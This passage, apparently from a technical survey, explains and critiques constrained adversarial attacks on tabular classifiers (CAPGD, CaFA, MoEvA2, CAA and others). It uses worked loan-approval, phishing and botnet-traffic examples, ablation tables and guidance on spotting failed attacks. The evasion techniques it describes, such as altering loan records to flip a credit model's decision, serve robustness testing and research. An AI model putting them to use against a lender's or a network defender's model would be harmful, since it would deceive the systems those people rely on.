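LowProFool, which ignores relations between features, never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points. CAPGD succeeded on every record where either of the other two attacks did, and on 6,597 more where both failed.

A weak attack can be misleading. On LCLD, RLN's accuracy was 68.3% both without an attack and under C-PGD. A tester with only C-PGD would have concluded that the attack had no effect on this network, even though CAPGD made it misclassify almost every loan.

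However, the comparison probably understates C-PGD's strength. C-PGD also had 10 iterations, and its schedule has seven stages, with a step of ε/10 in the first and a step ten times smaller in each new stage. With so few iterations, the published formula shrinks the step tenfold at every iteration. If each step has the length the schedule gives, all ten add up to about 0.11ε, or a ninth of the budget. In the 2021 tests, which ran 1,000 iterations, the step stayed at ε/10 for the first 142. Those tests used a different network and a smaller budget, but C-PGD did fool some LCLD models with valid examples.

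Simonetto and colleagues also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. These are the robust accuracies on LCLD, in per cent:

| Network | Full CAPGD | No repair | No original start | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| RLN | 0.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| STG | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
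| TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |

Every part helps on LCLD, but no single part accounts for the RLN result, since accuracy stays at or below 5.3% whichever part is removed. Removing a start also removes one of the two runs, so some of the benefit may come just from having a second try. The ablation did not include momentum.

The most useful component of CAPGD varies with the dataset. Repair made a clear difference only on LCLD, presumably because LCLD's rules include equalities such as the repayment formula. The rules for the other two datasets where CAPGD succeeded are mostly inequalities and "if … then" rules. The adaptive step mattered most on WiDS, where removing it raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%.

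### What defeats CAPGD on CTU-13

Simonetto and colleagues split the 360 constraints into four groups to find out why CAPGD failed on botnet traffic. Two of the groups contain one equation each, which involves 90 features and requires two sums of packet counts to be equal. The third group contains the 34 limits on bytes per packet, and the fourth contains 324 inequalities between statistics such as minimums and maximums.

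Dropping any one group of constraints made no difference to CAPGD, but enforcing only one group sometimes did. With only the limits on bytes per packet enforced, robust accuracy fell from 95.1% to 0% for VIME and from 96.1% to 31.4% for TabNet. Either of the two equations alone was enough to stop CAPGD on all five networks.

This is probably because the repair operator only handles equations with a single feature on the left. An equation between two sums doesn't have this form, so CAPGD has to satisfy it through gradient steps, which almost never produce exact equality. An evaluator could rearrange the equation to leave one mutable packet count on the left and let the operator recalculate it, although the new value might break a limit on that count.

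The number of constraints also affects robust accuracy. When Simonetto and colleagues enforced only random samples of the 324 inequalities, VIME's robust accuracy was 11.3% with a tenth of them, 37.8% with a quarter and 93.2% with half. This supports the explanation based on conflicting gradients, but the attack may also fail more often because more constraints leave fewer valid records to find. A shortage of valid records cannot fully explain TabNet's robustness to gradient attacks, because an evolutionary search under all 360 constraints reduced its robust accuracy to 0%.

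### Weights that grow while a constraint stays broken

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, address the scaling problem by giving each constraint its own changing weight. For constraint j, let v be the violation. Slightly simplified, the attack minimizes the size of the change plus terms of the form

λⱼ · v + ½ · ρⱼ · v²

The weight ρⱼ starts at 1. At regular intervals, the attack multiplies it by a constant above 1 if the constraint is still broken, up to a cap such as 10,000. If the constant is 2 and the account limit stays broken for five intervals, its ρⱼ reaches 32, while that of a satisfied constraint stays at 1. The second weight, λⱼ, increases by ρⱼ · v after each step. The squared term's slope shrinks with the violation, unlike that of an absolute difference. A similar pair of terms rewards misclassification.

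On LCLD, with 300 iterations and an L2 budget of 0.4, this attack had a valid success rate of 45.2%, compared with 19.4% for the evolutionary attack from the 2021 framework and zero for plain PGD. With 625 iterations and a population ten times as large, the evolutionary attack did better, at 69.4% to this attack's 56.6%. Nishad and colleagues did not compare their attack with CAPGD, so it is unclear which handles constraints better.

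### Telling a failed attack from a robust model

Other researchers now use CAPGD as a standard test, for example in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). High robust accuracy in such a test can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack's optimization failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six signs of a failed gradient attack. The evaluator can check for them in this order, with some changes for tabular data.

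**The evaluator should check the gradients on a few records before the attack.** If a gradient is exactly zero or can't be computed, the attack has no information about how to change the record. Rounding inside the model or extreme confidence can cause this. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect of extreme confidence on an image model whose gradients were almost all zero. Dividing its raw outputs by a constant left every decision unchanged but made PGD far more successful. The evaluator should also add tiny random changes to each record. If the loss varies by 10% or more on average, its gradient is too noisy to trust, and averaging the gradient over many such changes can help.

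**An attack should check every record on its path, not just the last one.** Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four popular Python libraries return the final point even if an earlier one fooled the model. One of these libraries is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose PGD code Simonetto and colleagues extended to build C-PGD, so C-PGD may have the same flaw. For tables, the check should look for records that are misclassified, valid and within budget.

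The evaluator should check that the attack has finished. Pintor and colleagues consider an attack unfinished if its best loss improved by at least 1% of the total range in the last 10 iterations. A default CAPGD run has only 10 iterations, so this test needs a longer run. The evaluator should plot the model's loss and the penalties separately, because L′ can rise while the attack is only repairing its own violations. TabularBench's *Attacks* documentation page points to a function that computes the loss of each constraint. A constraint whose penalty never reaches zero may need a different weight, a rewritten formula or a repair.

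If the attack used a surrogate, its output should be tested on both the surrogate and the target. Records that fool only the surrogate show that it imitates the target poorly, but provide little evidence about the target's robustness.

An evaluator can test an attack by removing its distance limit. An attack on an image model should then always succeed, because the permitted images include some from every class. In tabular data, immutable features can rule out every record of the other class, so the evaluator can first look for a real record that the model assigns to that class and that has the same immutable values as the record under attack. If one exists and satisfies any rules about how features may change, the attack should succeed, and a failure is the fault of the optimization.

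Running an attack at several budgets can also reveal whether it misses adversarial examples. Every record within a small budget is also within a larger one, so a perfect attack never does worse when the budget grows. When Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA, which follows CAPGD with an evolutionary search, the robust accuracy of STG on LCLD fell to 38.5% at ε = 1 but only to 48.9% at ε = 5. The attack must therefore have missed changes at ε = 5 that it had found at ε = 1. They suggest that conflicts between range limits and relations can produce invalid records at large budgets.

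Running a different kind of attack can reveal weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. On CTU-13, all three gradient attacks left TabNet's accuracy at 96.1%, but a version of Kulynych and colleagues' graph search cut it to 13.0%, and the evolutionary search cut it to 0%. STG's accuracy stayed at 95.3% under both searches, and CAA did no better against it at any budget from 0.25 to 5. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed even when none of their indicators is triggered.

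## Repairing invalid records during or after an attack

Gradient steps rarely make an equation hold exactly, as the two alternating loans showed. Many attacks therefore add a repair step that changes some features of an invalid record until it satisfies the constraints. The blog post *2. Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* favours repair because it can guarantee validity, which a penalty alone may not. The guarantee covers only the listed constraints. Repair also changes the record after the attack has chosen it, so the repaired record may no longer fool the model.

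### Recalculating a dependent feature

The repair operator in CAPGD, an attack by Simonetto and colleagues, handles constraints of the form f = ψ, where f is a single feature and ψ is a formula using other features. The operator calculates ψ and overwrites f with the result. If an attack step leaves a loan of 9,500 with an instalment of 352.14, the operator changes the instalment to 315.54 and keeps the loan amount the same. This is fast and exact, but it can't enforce a rule like "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", which gives no formula for either number.

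The recalculation often only imitates what the target system does anyway. *Tabular Bench*, the paper on the TabularBench benchmark, includes a diagram of a system that computes some features internally, as a lender's software calculates the instalment.

The repair operator can still misdirect the attack, because CAPGD computes its gradient without accounting for the repair. Suppose a model gives the loan of 10,000 a default score of 0.52, and the lender rejects loans that score 0.5 or higher. The score falls by 0.01 for every 500 taken off the amount or every 10 added to the instalment.

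| Loan | Amount | Instalment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 332.14 | 0.520 |
| After one gradient step | 9,500 | 352.14 | 0.490 |
| After the repair | 9,500 | 315.54 | 0.527 |
| A larger loan | 11,600 | 385.29 | 0.499 |

The repair leaves the applicant worse off than before the attack. The next gradient step lowers the amount again, and the score after repair rises further. CAPGD halves its step size when the loss stops rising, but this doesn't change the step's direction. Asking for more money would lower the score, because the larger instalment lowers it by more than the larger amount raises it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the repayment formula to compute the model's instalment input from the amount, so that the gradient for the amount includes its effect on the instalment.

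Repair still helped on LCLD in tests of CAPGD's components. Nassiri and colleagues left the repair operator out of their attack on foundation models. Their attack uses CAPGD's momentum and shrinking steps but enforces only the perturbation budget and each feature's observed range, so they avoid calling it CAPGD.

### Asking a solver for a valid record

When no formula gives the missing value, an attack can instead look for the nearest valid record. In the loan example, the attack lowered the amount by 500 to 9,500 but left the old instalment of 332.14. With the rate and term fixed, amounts divided by 40,000 and instalments divided by 1,600, the nearest valid loan in L2 distance is about 9,704 with an instalment of 322.31. This repair reverses 204 of the 500 reduction. Without rescaling, the nearest valid loan would be 9,500.55 with an instalment of 315.55, so how much of the attack's change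 remains depends on the choice of units.

A SAT solver, the kind of logical solver described earlier, accepts any valid record, not just the nearest one. CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, therefore keeps the solver close to the altered record in two ways. It fixes most features at the values TabPGD chose, and it limits how far the others can move. Those others are the freed features, and CaFA selects them as follows:

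1. For each feature, count how many constraints its current value satisfies on its own.
2. Rank the features from the lowest count to the highest.
3. Free the features at the top of the ranking and ask the solver, a program called Z3, for values that satisfy every constraint.
4. Use binary search to find the smallest number of freed features that works, up to half of them.

Sheatsley and colleagues' ranking relies on the form of the learned rules. One denial constraint from the earlier example requires a 36-month loan at 1% for less than 10,000 to have an instalment below 332.14. A loan satisfies this rule if its term is not 36 months, its rate is not 1%, its amount is at least 10,000 or its instalment is below 332.14. A feature that satisfies few rules on its own can change without breaking many, so freeing it gives the solver a good chance of finding a valid record. Binary search works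 because freeing an extra feature never removes a solution.

Neither the ranking nor the solver uses the model's score. For the altered loan of 9,500, the solver could satisfy the rule by lowering the instalment. If the ranking frees the loan amount instead, the solver has to raise that amount to at least 10,000, which undoes the attack.

### How a late repair undoes the attack

TabPGD stops as soon as the record fools the model, so the record is often only just across the decision boundary. CaFA runs the solver once, after TabPGD has finished, and no later gradient step can recover what the solver loses. The results on the bank data, for an ordinary neural network, show the trade:

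| Attack | Fools the model, before → after solver | Valid, before → after | Both, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% → 30.9% | 4.9% → 48.5% | 4.9% → 14.1% |
| TabPGD | 77.1% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 56.7% | 9.9% → 28.4% |
| TabPGD, changing fewer features | 78.1% → 44.7% | 16.2% → 66.4% | 16.0% → 27.3% |

The solver made many more records valid, but every attack lost a large share of its misclassifications. The share of records that were both valid and misclassified still rose for every attack. PGD lost the most misclassifications, probably because its large changes broke more constraints and needed larger repairs.

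The variant that changes fewer features lost more misclassifications to repair than plain TabPGD on all three datasets (31 points against 21 on phishing, 33 against 23 on bank, 22 against 14 on Adult). This is probably because it removes every change the attack doesn't need, which leaves the score too close to the threshold to absorb the repair. An evaluator could try continuing the attack until the score is well past the threshold, at 0.45 instead of 0.499, before calling the solver, though this uses more of the budget.

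The solver also failed to find a valid record for many clients. The learned rules, which also reject many real records, caused some of these failures.

### CaFA against earlier attacks

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with PGD, C-PGD and MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack from the 2021 framework. They attacked 1,000 records in each of three runs and counted an altered record as valid if it satisfied the mined denial constraints. These are the valid success rates against the ordinary neural network:

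| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| CaFA, changing fewer features | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| PGD, then the solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |

Against TabNet, the variant that changes fewer features reached 44.1%, 17.6% and 43.7%, and MoEvA2 reached 37.3%, 12.6% and 30.7%.

The comparison favours CaFA in one respect, because PGD and C-PGD ran with almost no limit on how far they could change a record (ε = 100 and a step size of 1 on normalized features). Both fooled the network at least 99% of the time, and their records failed almost entirely because they were invalid. Ben-Tov and colleagues say they chose settings that maximized valid success, but a tighter limit seems an obvious way to break fewer constraints.

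The measures of how much an attack alters a record here are the number of features it changes and the largest change to any numerical feature as a share of that feature's range. Both are averages over the valid records that fooled the network.

| Attack | Phishing (10 features) | Bank (11 features) | Adult (13 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 5.5 features, 0.9% | 6.7 features, 1.5% | 5.1 features, 1.5% |
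| CaFA, changing fewer features | 3.1 features, 2% | 4.1 features, 1.2% | 3.2 features, 1.1% |
| MoEvA2 | 2.0 features, 20% | 2.8 features, 7% | 6.0 features, 9% |

MoEvA2 changed fewer features on two of the datasets but changed them by much more. Which is easier depends on the attacker, and someone who can edit a web page freely may prefer one large change to three small ones. PGD followed by the solver changed 7.9 features on bank and 9.7 on Adult. C-PGD changed many features, changed them by a large amount, or both.

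Both versions of CaFA ran roughly as fast as PGD and faster than the other attacks that use constraints. The solver took up much of the time, though less when TabPGD had changed fewer features. Ben-Tov and colleagues timed 500 records one at a time, which probably favors CaFA because PGD can process a large batch of records together. They also warn that CaFA may be too slow to generate adversarial examples during training.

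### CaFA on kernel machines

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used CaFA in November 2026 to compare a neural network with two kernel machines, which score a record by its similarity to each training record. Kernel ridge regression uses a fixed similarity measure, while a recursive feature machine learns which features should count most. The table gives accuracy after the solver stage with ε = 0.03.

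| Model | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 38.1% | 80.8% | 61.3% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 36.8% | 85.6% | 45.4% |
| Recursive feature machine | 56.4% | 66.2% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that kernel machines are more robust on phishing and bank, and the neural network on Adult. On phishing, however, only the recursive feature machine clearly beats the network, and on bank, at this budget, only ridge regression does.

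The bank result means little in any case, because only about 5,200 of the 45,000 clients bought the service. A model that always predicts "no" would be 88% accurate, and no attack could change its predictions.

The paper calculates accuracy only on the records that satisfy the constraints at each stage, so these figures also differ from robust accuracy as defined earlier, and each model is scored on a different subset. This explains why ridge regression's accuracy on the bank data rose from 89.7% without an attack to 91.9% after TabPGD with ε = 0.075. The comparison would be fair if every model were scored on the same records and invalid outputs counted as failed attacks.

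### Moving gradually towards validity

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* replaces the single repair with many small ones. Its method, CARDIFF, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise that has been added to real records. The attack alternates between several PGD steps and several denoising steps, and it ends with denoising. After each denoising step, it also moves the record against the constraint violations:

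xₜ₋₁ = x′ₜ₋₁ + γ · δ

Here x′ₜ₋₁ is the denoised record, and δ is the direction in which the violation Φ falls fastest. For LCLD, Φ is the sum of squared violations used earlier to compare CAPGD with PGD. The step length γ balances two aims, staying near the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean record and reducing Φ. In practice the researchers gave the second aim almost no weight, which simplifies the length to

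γ = d · cos θ

where d is the distance to that estimate and θ is the angle between δ and the direction of the estimate. If the two directions agree, the step is long. If they differ by more than 90 degrees, γ is negative and the step increases the violation.

| Attack on LCLD | Robust accuracy | Violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

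CARDIFF came much closer to validity than the other attacks and fooled the model more often than PGD, but its Φ was still 1.8 rather than zero. A loan whose instalment was wrong by 1.36 would have a Φ of about 1.8, and the repayment formula allowed an error of only half a cent. The paper doesn't report what share of records were valid, so its robust accuracy can't be converted into a success rate that counts only valid records.

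The method needs smooth constraints, so it has to approximate "if … then" rules. It also needs a starting point near real data, because a record that starts too far away can settle at a point that still violates the constraints. An evaluator could use CARDIFF to bring a record close to satisfying the constraints, then recalculate the instalment exactly.

### Scaling back the change

Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) present an algorithm called TCGE in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*. It takes the change proposed by an ordinary white-box or black-box attack and applies as much of it as the constraints allow. They tested TCGE in four domains and report that it was faster and more effective than an attack built specifically for constrained tables.

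The simplest form of this idea multiplies the whole change by a number t between 0 and 1 and looks for the largest t that gives a valid record. Suppose a loan record lists 11 accounts, 9 of them open, and an attack raises the number of open accounts to 14. At t = 0.4, the record has 11 open accounts, the most it can have, since open accounts cannot exceed the total. The scaled change is never larger than the original, so it stays within budget, and it does not alter immutable features.

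This simple version fails when features must satisfy an equation. If the attack lowers the amount by 500 and raises the instalment by 20, every t above 0 breaks the repayment formula, so the record stays as it was. TCGE supports non-linear relations and dependencies between features, so it presumably does more than shrink the change along a straight line. Alhussien and colleagues also say that it guarantees records that are both valid and evasive. Starting from a valid record makes it possible to guarantee validity, but no algorithm can guarantee evasion, because a record may have no valid adversarial example within the budget.

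### Circular dependencies

Suppose the loan table also lists the total repaid and the total interest, and the evaluator writes these repair rules (ignoring rounding):

- instalment = amount × 0.0332143
- total repaid = 36 × instalment
- amount = total repaid − interest

For the original loan, the total repaid is 11,957.15 and the interest is 1,957.15. The attack lowers the amount to 9,500. The repair then sets the instalment to 315.54, the total to 11,359.29 and the amount to 9,402.14. The new amount makes the instalment wrong again. A second pass lowers the amount to 9,285.13, and each later pass moves it further from 10,000.

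Rewriting the last rule as "interest = total repaid − amount" fixes this. The amount now determines the instalment, the instalment determines the total, and the total and amount determine the interest, so one pass is enough. The constraint layer in *2b. Constrained Adversarial DGMs (C-AdvDGMs)*, a blog post on the generative attacks discussed earlier, also repairs records according to a stated feature order and makes the smallest adjustment it can. If the rules contain a circular dependency that rewriting can't remove, the evaluator needs a solver that treats them as simultaneous equations.

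### Repairs that change immutable fields

A solver can also make the loan of 9,500 valid by leaving the instalment at 332.14 and raising the monthly rate to about 1.3%. The applicant can't set the rate, so the mutability mask must apply to the repair as well as to the gradient steps. A solver needs added conditions like R = x_R. A formula needs a check that the attacker or the system can change the feature on its left side.

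### Budget first or repair first

CAPGD repairs the record after bringing it back within the budget, so the repair can push it over again. Suppose the L2 budget is 0.0125, and the attack uses all of it to lower the loan amount by 500. Recalculating the instalment changes its rescaled value by 0.0104. The repaired loan is valid, but its total distance is now 0.0162, which is 30% over the budget.

Repairing the record before capping the changes can break the formula instead. Suppose the L∞ budget is 0.0125 and the attack lowers the amount to 9,200. The repair sets the instalment to 305.57. Capping each feature's change then gives an amount of 9,500 and an instalment of 312.14, which is 3.40 below the value the formula requires.

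CaFA may have the same problem. On TabNet and the phishing data, the largest change to any feature in a record averaged 0.05 of that feature's range across the valid successes, although the attack's budget, ε, was 1/30, or about 0.033. At least some of those records must have exceeded the budget, probably because TabPGD and the solver each had a separate limit of 1/30, which allows a total change of about 0.067. Ben-Tov and colleagues count any valid record that fools the model as a success, without checking the distance.

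After CAPGD finishes, the code from Simonetto and colleagues accepts a record only if it satisfies the constraints, fools the model and lies within ε of the original. This prevents false successes, but checking only at the end can miss an earlier record that would have passed all three tests, which is another reason to check every record on the attack's path.

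## Evolutionary search for valid adversarial examples

CAPGD follows one path from each starting point, and a penalty or a repair can steer that path away from the records that fool the model. An evolutionary search works on a few hundred altered records at once, changing them at random and keeping the most promising. It needs no gradient, so penalties with two minima and scores that change in jumps pose no particular difficulty. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes this kind of search as particularly useful when changes must satisfy semantic, structural or functional constraints.

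The best-known evolutionary search for tabular data is MoEvA2, the second attack in Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 framework. Later papers call it MOEVA, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* describes it as the state of the art among search attacks that respect domain constraints.

### Three objectives

MoEvA2 gives every altered record x three numbers, all of which it tries to minimize:

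- g₁(x) is the model's score for the class the attacker wants to escape, such as the probability of default.
- g₂(x) is the distance between x and the original record.
- g₃(x) is the sum of the penalties for broken constraints.

A record counts as a success if g₁ is below the decision threshold, g₂ is at most ε and g₃ is zero. The search doesn't need the threshold because it minimizes g₁. With more than two classes, g₁ is the score of the correct class, or 1 minus the score of the class the attacker wants.

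Dyrmishi and colleagues credit MoEvA2 with balancing its three objectives automatically, which it does by keeping them separate. Adding them into one number would be simpler, but someone would then have to decide how much distance to accept for a given drop in score. The earlier search attack on the Luxembourg overdraft system needed tuning and expert knowledge of that system.

### Pareto dominance

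One record dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Take the loan of 10,000 with a default score of 0.52, and the model whose score falls by 0.01 for every 500 taken off the amount. The analyst divides amounts by 40,000, instalments by 1,600 and incomes by 150,000. Three altered versions might look like this:

| Candidate | Change | Score | Distance | Penalty |
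|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income raised by 3,000 | 0.495 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| B | Amount lowered by 500, old instalment | 0.510 | 0.0125 | 0.0104 |
| C | Amount lowered by 1,000, old instalment | 0.500 | 0.0250 | 0.0208 |

A beats C on all three objectives, so A dominates C. A has a better score and penalty than B, but B is closer to the original, so neither dominates the other. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because C has a better score, but B has a better penalty and is closer to the original.

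Non-dominated sorting puts every record that no other record dominates into the first front, which here contains A and B. The algorithm then sets them aside and repeats the comparison among the rest, so C forms the second front.

B shares the first front with A even though it is invalid and the lender would still reject it. Keeping invalid records can help the search because a later mutation may make them valid. Suppose a mutation raises only the instalment, to 385.29. The score falls to 0.467, but the record breaks the repayment formula. If a later mutation raises the amount to 11,600, the formula holds again and the score is 0.499, which is enough for approval. A search that immediately discarded every invalid record would have to make both changes in a single step.

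Dominance compares candidates on each objective separately, so it needs no weights between the objectives. But the third objective still sums the penalties, so their units matter as much as they do in C-PGD.

### One generation

The search starts with a population of copies of the original record. Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA, the combined attack described below, with a population of 200 and ran it for 100 generations, producing 100 new records, or children, in each. Each generation has four steps.

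In the selection step, the algorithm picks parents from the population. The main text of the 2021 paper describes a binary tournament, which draws two records and picks the one that dominates the other. But the paper's pseudo-code and the version in Simonetto's thesis draw parents at random, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check the released code.

**Crossover.** Two-point crossover cuts both parents' lists of features at the same two places and swaps the middle parts. Suppose the columns are amount, instalment, income and open accounts:

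| Record | Amount | Instalment | Income | Open accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 10,000 | 332.14 | 43,000 | 12 |
| Parent 2 | 9,000 | 298.93 | 40,000 | 11 |
| Child, swapping income only | 10,000 | 332.14 | 40,000 | 12 |
| Child, swapping instalment and income | 10,000 | 298.93 | 40,000 | 12 |

Simonetto and colleagues chose this operator because children keep their parents' feature values, which helps preserve validity. Here the first child is valid, but the second is not, because its instalment is 33.21 too low. Related columns are more likely to stay together if they are adjacent in the table. Crossover has no effect in the first generation, because all the parents are identical.

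**Mutation.** Polynomial mutation changes some of the child's mutable features by random amounts, and small changes are more likely than large ones. In its basic form, it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and moves the feature by δ times its range, where

δ = (2u)^(1/(κ+1)) − 1 if u < 0.5

δ = 1 − (2(1 − u))^(1/(κ+1)) otherwise

A larger κ keeps the changes smaller. With κ = 20, a common setting, and an income range of 150,000, a draw of u = 0.6 raises income by about 1,600 and a draw of 0.9 raises it by about 11,100. MoEvA2's mutation satisfies every rule that concerns a single feature, so it does not change immutable features and keeps values within their boundaries. It can still break relations between features, and the third objective measures those violations.

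**Survival.** Adding the children brings the population to 300 records, of which 200 survive. The algorithm sorts all 300 into fronts and keeps whole fronts in order until the next one would exceed the limit of 200. If the first three fronts contain 120, 60 and 50 records, the first two fill 180 places and the third supplies the other 20.

MoEvA2 makes that last choice using reference directions, which are lines that fan out through the space of the three objectives, following an algorithm called R-NSGA-III. The algorithm links each record to its nearest line and favours records linked to lines with few survivors, so the population keeps a range of compromises between score, distance and validity. Without this step, the survivors could all be barely altered loans that the lender still rejects.

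After the last generation, MoEvA2 returns the whole population with each record's three objective values, and the evaluator looks for a record that meets all three success conditions.

### Starting from a valid record

Simonetto and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that starting the search from copies of the original record worked better than starting from random records. The original satisfies every constraint, whereas a random loan near it would almost never satisfy the repayment formula. A child that changes only the income keeps the original's amount, rate, term and instalment, so it still satisfies the formula.

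The same reasoning probably explains how the search handles the two equations that stopped CAPGD on CTU-13. A child that leaves an equation's 90 features unchanged still satisfies that equation, and changes to its other features may fool the model.

The search will rarely find adversarial examples that require changing both sides of an equation. For example, if the instalment must match the repayment formula to within half a cent, a mutated loan amount has to land within about 15 cents of the value that satisfies the formula. The published algorithm has no repair step, so an evaluator with a rule like this should recalculate the instalment after every mutation.

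### Random forests

MoEvA2 searches by trial and needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it also works on random forests, even though their scores change in jumps. If a mutation raises the income by 100 without crossing a split, a value at which one of the trees sends records down different branches, the score stays at 0.52 and the distance grows, so the original dominates the new record. If a larger mutation crosses a split and lowers the score to 0.515, the original is better only in distance, so it doesn't dominate the new record, which can survive.

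In the 2021 tests, MoEvA2 found valid adversarial examples for forests on all four datasets, for between 5% and 42% of the attacked records. The search would have much less guidance if the target returned only "accept" or "reject", because its first objective would then have only two possible values and wouldn't measure how close a record is to the threshold.

### CAA: gradient first, then search

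Each record costs MoEvA2 about 10,000 model evaluations at the settings above, while CAPGD needs 10 iterations from each of two starting points. Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, combines the two to save time:

1. Set aside the records that the model already misclassifies.
2. Run CAPGD on the rest.
3. Keep each output that is valid, misclassified and within ε.
4. Run MoEvA2 on the records for which CAPGD failed, starting again from the original versions.
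5. Apply the same three checks, and count every remaining record as correctly classified.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on the same five networks and four datasets as CAPGD, again with an L2 budget of 0.5. Each cell shows robust accuracy (%) under MoEvA2 alone, then under CAA.

| Network | Phishing addresses | LCLD | WiDS (intensive care) | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 18.2 → 8.9 | 10.7 → 7.9 | 59.2 → 45.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
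| RLN | 23.6 → 10.8 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 67.7 → 60.9 | 94.0 → 94.0 |
| VIME | 56.5 → 49.5 | 24.1 → 2.4 | 59.4 → 50.3 | 40.8 → 40.8 |
| STG | 58.2 → 58.0 | 55.4 → 53.6 | 68.8 → 63.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| TabNet | 17.5 → 11.0 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 13.9 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The paper reports that CAA outperformed all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings. Three of these are on CTU-13, where CAPGD found no successful adversarial examples and CAA's result is the same as MoEvA2's. In the other 14, robust accuracy was 0.2 to 6.8 points lower under CAA than under the better of its two components. CAA keeps every success of both components and so can hardly do worse than either, which makes the margin more informative than the number of wins.

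Neither component was reliably stronger. CAPGD left a lower robust accuracy than MoEvA2 in 10 settings, MoEvA2 did so in 8, and both failed completely in 2. This is a little surprising, since the paper introduces search attacks as slower but more successful. An evaluator who ran only MoEvA2 against VIME on LCLD would have reported a robust accuracy of 24.1% instead of 2.4%, perhaps partly because CAPGD repairs the instalment and MoEvA2 doesn't. MoEvA2 was stronger against TabNet on CTU-13, where CAPGD had no effect.

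The overlap between the attacks supports the same conclusion. Simonetto and colleagues counted 477 records that only CAPGD could break and 953 that only MoEvA2 could break. They also ran BF\*, the limited version of Kulynych and colleagues' graph search, which broke only five records that the other two had not.

BF\* was still the strongest attack in one setting, STG on LCLD, where it reduced robust accuracy to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA, but took 3.4 times as long. The researchers left it out of CAA because it required too much computation. The running times below, in seconds, are the lowest and highest across the five networks.

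| Dataset | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | BF\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 1–8 | 70–165 | 17–73 | 27–444 |
| LCLD | 1–5 | 49–124 | 10–83 | 147–754 |
| WiDS | 2–5 | 48–77 | 25–59 | 440–10,472 |
| CTU-13 | 4–9 | 98–157 | 110–182 | 12–924 |

CAA saves the most time when CAPGD succeeds on most of the records. Against RLN on LCLD, it took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MoEvA2. CAA was faster than MoEvA2 in all 15 settings outside CTU-13 and slower in all five on CTU-13, where every record went on to the evolutionary search. The paper reports an overhead below 14% on CTU-13, but its times for TabNet, 157 seconds for MoEvA2 and 182 for CAA, give 16%.

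Simonetto and colleagues recommend CAA as the minimum test for new defences, and others have adopted it. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used it to score more than 200 models, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* applied it to foundation models. Readers of these scores should check how long the search ran.

### How search effort changes the verdict

At the default of 100 generations, four of the five networks on CTU-13 kept at least some robust accuracy, and three kept 94% or more. Simonetto and colleagues then varied the number of generations and left the CAPGD stage unchanged. These are the robust accuracies under CAA, in per cent:

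| Network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 100 generations, RLN looks about as robust as STG. At 1,000, the attack succeeds on every record against RLN but on none of the records that STG classifies correctly. In the 2021 tests, a larger budget had the same effect on a different network. MoEvA2's valid success rate on CTU-13 rose from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000.

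The constraints seem to have delayed the attack on VIME without protecting the network. After 100 generations, VIME's robust accuracy was 40.8% with all 360 constraints in force and 2.4% without the 324 inequalities between traffic statistics. After 1,000 generations, it was 0.2% even with all the constraints.

This explanation doesn't fit STG. Its robust accuracy stayed at 95.3% even when the researchers enforced only one of the four groups of constraints, so something other than the number of constraints must be stopping the attack. STG learns which features to use, and it may have selected some of the 324 that the attacker can't change. An evaluator could test this by changing the mutable features and measuring how much the score changes. TabTransformer is less resistant, since its robust accuracy fell to 86.5% when the L2 budget rose to 5.

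Outside CTU-13, increasing the search from 100 to 1,000 generations also lowered robust accuracy on phishing addresses, from 11.0% to 0.3% for TabNet and from 49.5% to 28.5% for VIME. The intensive-care results changed by less than 5 points.

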